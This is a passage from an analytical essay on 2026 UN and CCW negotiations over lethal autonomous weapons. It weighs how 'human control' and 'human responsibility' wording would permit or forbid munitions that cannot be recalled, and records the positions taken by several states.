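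On the last day of the same meeting, according to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated its understanding that "control and human judgment" sets no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and does not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. On this reading the elements permit version A, since existing law has always allowed shells and missiles that nobody can call back. If states instead make the ability to deactivate a weapon an obligation in a later instrument, they will forbid version A. The Turkish delegate also said that the group's work should not serve as a step towards a binding instrument.

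The compromise left out a paragraph from an earlier version that told states not to make, acquire or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law. The chair removed it on 3 September, explaining, according to the United Nations transcript of that morning, that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing duties. Austria later complained that a few delegations had proposed changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists an event during the same week with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

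The parts on responsibility were much less disputed. In the United Nations transcript of the first reactions, Peru's delegate said the major achievements included the statements that accountability cannot pass to machines and that these weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human control and command. The chair's explanation, in a United Nations transcript, that the people who control a system may not be the same as those in the broader chain of command is more useful to an inquiry. In version B, they are the operator and the commander. A rule that places them both in a responsible chain does not determine how to divide the blame between them.

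### Geneva and New York, autumn 2026

The expert group had asked the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention, from 16 to 20 November, to endorse its elements and decide how to continue. Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed before the conference to negotiate rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. The proposal failed, and early on 21 November, after a night of negotiation, the conference agreed instead that the experts should "elaborate" an instrument within two years. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding commitments.

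The new mandate lets the experts recommend a binding protocol or something weaker, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called the outcome a significant achievement, although the Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Any one of the 128 parties can block a decision, so a state that rejects a duty of control can probably keep that duty out of the instrument.

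The General Assembly in New York decides by majority, so no single state can block a decision there. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold consultations open to every UN member, as Human Rights Watch reported at the time. The United States and a few others had kept a mandate for negotiations out of that text. A year later, in *Resolution 80/57*, states reaffirmed the existing rule that nobody may use a weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law. In October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, went further and approved a resolution on negotiations. The ICRC, in a statement quoted by Anews, describes it as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. The full Assembly votes after the committee, and neither vote obliges a state to give up a weapon.

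### Whether talk of responsibility lets more weapons through

The texts give the political charge some support. The 2019 guiding principles and the American proposal of "good faith human judgement and care" both permit version A as long as a responsible person launches the munition carefully. The ICRC's 2021 recommendations would not permit it, and neither would a duty to be able to deactivate every weapon. Governments that want to keep such munitions therefore have good reason to prefer the language of responsibility.

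The word "control" does not forbid much by itself either. In September 2026 Russia's delegate called human control over these weapons an important element in complying with the law, but in the same speech rejected any new restriction, arguing that states should choose the forms and methods of control for themselves. The United States refuses the word, yet its directive would require senior officials to review the radar munition. An army that is free to define control can define it as the decision to launch. Only the specific provisions on targets, area, time and deactivation bear on version A, and a state could put those into a text about responsibility too.

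Governments also set a weaker standard for responsibility than the philosophers do. A military that applied the tracking and tracing conditions before each launch would not fire the munition near an airport or when the commander had been misinformed about what it can recognise. The principle that humans retain responsibility would not prevent either launch as long as states consider a chain of command enough to satisfy it. It would be unfair to blame the Delft account for this, but a government could use it to justify a weapon without an abort command while ignoring the account's other conditions.

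States can demand both human control and human responsibility. After a vote in 2023, Egypt's delegate said that an algorithm must not be in full control of decisions to kill and that human responsibility must be preserved whatever the weapon (United Nations, *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*). A state that makes both demands will not accept an assurance about one as an answer to the other.

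Opponents reply that a strict demand for control amounts to a ban. Singapore's objection is along these lines, and Mako and Al-Thani warn that a rigid requirement could force operators to remain in constant manual mode. The strength of this reply depends on how strict the demand is. If a human has to select every target, the demand does ban all weapons that select their own. If people only have to be able to stop the weapon, many autonomous weapons comply, including version B. An air defence crew, for example, may be too slow to judge each incoming missile but still able to switch the system off after the first mistake.

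A duty to provide an abort command would therefore ban only weapons that are off the loop. Some campaigners, such as Article 36, openly asked for a ban along with the duty of control, so accusing them of hiding one is hardly fair. The accusation is fairer against governments that call for control while assuring their own armed forces that no weapon is at risk of a ban.

Even this limited ban has a military drawback, because an abort command needs a radio link, which an enemy will try to jam. Engineers could satisfy the duty by making the munition break off when it loses contact, but it would then be useless against air defences that jam well. Wood would rather have the army set tighter limits before launch, and in an empty desert these may protect civilians as well as an abort command would. They will protect civilians less well near a town, where someone may switch on a radar at any time.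 There the state has to decide whether destroying the enemy's radars is worth the risk to other people's radars.
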